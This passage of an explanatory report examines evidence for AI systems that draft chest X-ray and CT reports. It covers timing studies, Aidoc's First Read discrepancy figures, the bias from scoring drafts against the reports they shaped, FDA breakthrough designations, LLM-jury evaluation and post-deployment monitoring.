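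| Urgency according to the AI | X-rays | Median time without AI | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 415 | 2 min | 12 s |
| Not urgent | 169 | 2 min | 33 s |
| Urgent | 442 | 2 min | 55 s |
| Critical | 28 | 3 min | 1 min 56 s |

The size of the saving is uncertain because the hospital's image archive timed the first session and the AI platform timed the second. The archive's times appear to be in whole minutes, which would explain why three of the four medians are exactly 2. In the second session, the radiologists had also already seen the X-rays and had to use the tool. The patients' actual reports presumably came from the first session, so a mistake in the second would have harmed no one.

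Sridharan and colleagues also report a 90.6% fall in turnaround time. They measured turnaround from the start of a radiologist's reporting session, so it isn't how long a patient or doctor waited for a result.

A 12-second check could be safe, because an experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds to recognise a normal chest. Much of the original two minutes may have been spent on dictation and menus. In the chest X-ray experiment by Hong's group, unaided readings averaged 34 seconds. If the template mainly removed typing, the radiologists may have looked at the image for as long as before.

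Radiologists may instead have looked less carefully because the AI had already called the X-ray normal. Sridharan and colleagues argue against this because radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases, which the team takes as a sign of active checking. But the triage rule implies that a "normal" X-ray had no AI findings to remove. All 492 cases with a removal must then have been among the other 639 X-rays, so radiologists rejected something in 77% of the X-rays the AI had flagged. This shows that they were willing to overrule false alarms, but not that they searched for disease the AI had missed.

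The radiologists added a finding in only 3.1% of cases. The AI may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have missed the same things. In an earlier test at this hospital, the system's sensitivity ranged from 82% to 93% across its urgency levels, so some misses are likely.

The study did not assess accuracy, but its design would make a first check easy. Each radiologist had already reported the same X-rays without AI, so the team could count the findings in those reports that are missing from the 12-second ones. The team could then use CT scans or a third reader to determine which report was right.

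Even a good result would not transfer directly to free-text drafts. Checking a few tags takes less reading than checking a paragraph, and a fixed template can't contain an invented comparison with an earlier X-ray.

### Aidoc's First Read results

The most favourable figures on the quality of signed reports come from Aidoc, a company that sells AI software to hospitals and is developing a draft-writing system called First Read. On 30 November 2026 it released preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists rated the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which had involved First Read.

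| Share of reports | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| CT: reviewer agreed | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter | 2.4% | 4.4% |

Aidoc describes the chest X-ray result as a 31% reduction. In absolute terms it is 1.5 percentage points, or one fewer important discrepancy in every 67 reports. That would be valuable if First Read caused it. Northwestern's peer review could not have detected a change of this size, because that would take about 2,700 reports in each group.

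It is unclear how Aidoc assigned cases to the two groups, or whether radiologists chose when to use First Read. Blinding the reviewers does not correct for differences between the groups. Suppose important discrepancies occur in 1% of reports on normal X-rays and 8% of reports on abnormal ones, with or without First Read. If 67% of the X-rays in the First Read group were normal and 46% in the other group, the overall rates would be 3.3% and 4.8% even though the software had no effect. Different radiologists, hospitals or shifts could produce a similar gap. Random assignment would make these imbalances unlikely, and a breakdown by radiologist and type of X-ray would at least reveal some of them.

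To rule out harm from wrong drafts, Aidoc would also need to publish the discrepancy rate for those X-rays separately.

### When the signed report starts as the draft

When a radiologist produces the signed report by editing an AI draft, that report is no longer an independent standard for scoring the draft. In the worked example, Candidate C was correct but worded differently from an independently written reference, and its BLEU-2 score was 0. If the radiologist had first seen Candidate C as a draft and signed it unchanged, the same text would have scored 1.

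Wrong drafts can also score well. If the radiologist signs Candidate A without noticing that it names the wrong side, the draft matches the reference exactly and gets a perfect score. Better metrics such as GREEN and CRIMSON don't fix this, because they also compare the draft with the signed report. Drafts therefore score higher when radiologists check them less carefully.

Northwestern's data give an idea of how closely signed reports follow the drafts. Huang and colleagues calculated a word error rate, which is usually a measure for speech recognition:

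word error rate = (words substituted + words added + words deleted) / words in the draft

For chest X-rays, the median was 0.31, so a typical 100-word draft needed 31 word changes. In a quarter of cases, the rate was 0.16 or lower. For other body parts, the median was 0.63. These rates would probably be higher if the radiologists had written their reports without seeing the drafts, but nobody knows by how much, because no one wrote an independent report on the same X-rays. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest having two radiologists read each X-ray.

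The word error rate is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose the radiologist corrects each of the three candidates to match the reference text. Candidate A needs one change in nine words, a rate of 0.11. Candidate B omits "no" and so falsely reports a pneumothorax, but it needs only one added word, a rate of 0.13. Candidate C is medically correct but needs seven substitutions, a rate of 0.78.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. If a hospital drafts reports with one company's model and then tests a competitor's model against the signed reports, the competitor's model scores lower wherever its wording differs from the first model's. It also scores lower when it correctly reports a finding that the first model left out and the radiologist overlooked. A new model trained on those signed reports would learn the first model's reporting patterns, including some of its mistakes.

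A silent test, in which the model writes drafts that radiologists don't see, largely avoids this because their reports remain independent. Northwestern's pneumothorax test came close, although some radiologists were using the drafts in the same months. After launch, a hospital can withhold drafts for a small random share of X-rays and use only those X-rays for scoring. This prevents the drafts from influencing the reports they are scored against, but the scores would still have their other weaknesses.

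### Breakthrough designations and clearance

In the US, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell diagnostic software for clinical use. Two developers of report-drafting systems announced in 2026 that they had received a Breakthrough Device Designation, which is not permission to sell, though the two are easily confused.

In June, Aidoc received an FDA breakthrough device designation for using First Read to analyse chest X-rays and write preliminary report text (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The planned reports would cover more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced a designation for its own report-drafting software, which also uses earlier images, earlier reports and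 the patient's history.

The FDA's Breakthrough Device designation gives a company more contact with FDA staff during development and priority when it applies for permission to sell the device. The FDA grants it to devices that could reasonably be expected to improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious conditions. The company does not have to prove at that stage that the device is safe and effective. Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that its software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared or approved it. It also states that only 16% of devices with the designation have received permission for sale. Designation is therefore a long way from clearance, though the other devices have not necessarily failed, since some are presumably still in development.

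The release also reports that showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In an internal test on 14 important findings, the draft included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The second figure is promising, but it covers only cases where a draft could help. Judging safety would also require data on the findings that the radiologist saw but the draft missed, the findings that the draft invented, and what radiologists did with each.

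Some chest X-ray software has full clearance, but for finding abnormalities rather than writing reports about them. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a DeepHealth product that the FDA cleared in September to help radiologists detect and locate abnormalities. Its developer built it from a foundation model, a large general model trained on many images, as vision-language models are.

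As of early December 2026, First Read and Harrison.ai's draft writer are both still investigational in the US. It is unclear whether any other vision-language system that drafts chest X-ray reports has full clearance in the US, the European Union or Korea. Each jurisdiction makes its own decisions, so a US designation has no legal force in the EU or Korea. Use in a hospital doesn't show that a system has been cleared. Northwestern's radiologists used their system's drafts for real patients, yet Huang and colleagues describe regulatory approval of its alert function as a possible later step.

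### What evidence regulators need

The usual evidence for software that marks findings on X-rays is its accuracy against an expert standard, often with a reader study comparing radiologists' performance with and without it. Both are more relevant to safety than BLEU or RadGraph F1, because they measure whether the software or the radiologist found the disease.

Free-text reports are harder to test this way. A typical reader study has a few hundred cases, which is too few to test rare findings. First Read is supposed to cover more than 100 findings. Researchers can add rare cases, but even 50 examples of each of 100 findings would require up to 5,000 X-rays. They would also need to check for statements that no list of findings would include, such as an invented comparison or a conversation with a doctor that never took place.

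The FDA is funding research into an alternative. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, describes an 18-month contract that began in June 2026. Cognita will use several language models to grade human-written and machine-written reports on about 1 million exams, a method that builds on GREEN. Radiologists will review the cases with serious disagreements and decide whether the draft, the grading models or something else was at fault. With so many exams, Cognita can also compare results across patient groups, hospitals, equipment makers and rare diseases.

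Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. If they all miss the same errors, the vote still misses 20%, and the judges don't disagree in a way that could alert a radiologist. Judges that compare a report with a reference report can also all be misled by the reference's errors and omissions, including any carried over from an AI draft.

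Cognita also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its owner, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, announced its own results for vision-language models in November 2026. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* (2026) reports about 40% better detection on average in a study of over 237,000 exams. The FDA contract is for developing and validating a method, and regulators would need independent confirmation before relying on the method to judge products.

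### Monitoring after deployment

A model's performance may change after launch when a hospital buys new X-ray machines, treats different patients or installs an update, so hospitals need to keep checking it. Northwestern's system is a useful starting point because it logs every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. Hospitals can use these records to see that something has changed, but not to tell whether the reports are right.

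Incident reports are also weak evidence. Harrison.ai states that it has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents reported. Its report-drafting tool is still investigational, so that record must come largely from other products. A missed nodule is reported as an incident only if someone later finds the cancer, looks back at the old X-ray and links the miss to the software.

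A better method is to have a second radiologist read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the draft or the signed report. The Singapore hospital reported 145,063 chest X-rays in one year, so a 1% sample would be about 1,450. If 3% of the signed reports had critical errors, the sample would contain about 44 of them, and the hospital could estimate the rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. A single month's sample would contain only three or four errors, too few to distinguish a real rise in the error rate from chance.

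To find out whether the drafts cause the errors, the hospital would also need reports written without drafts. If it withheld drafts at random for a small share of X-rays and had 1,450 reports from each group checked in a year, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in critical errors from 3% to 5%. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their results, which works only if they use the same version of the software and the same definition of a critical error. They would have to restart the count after a major update.
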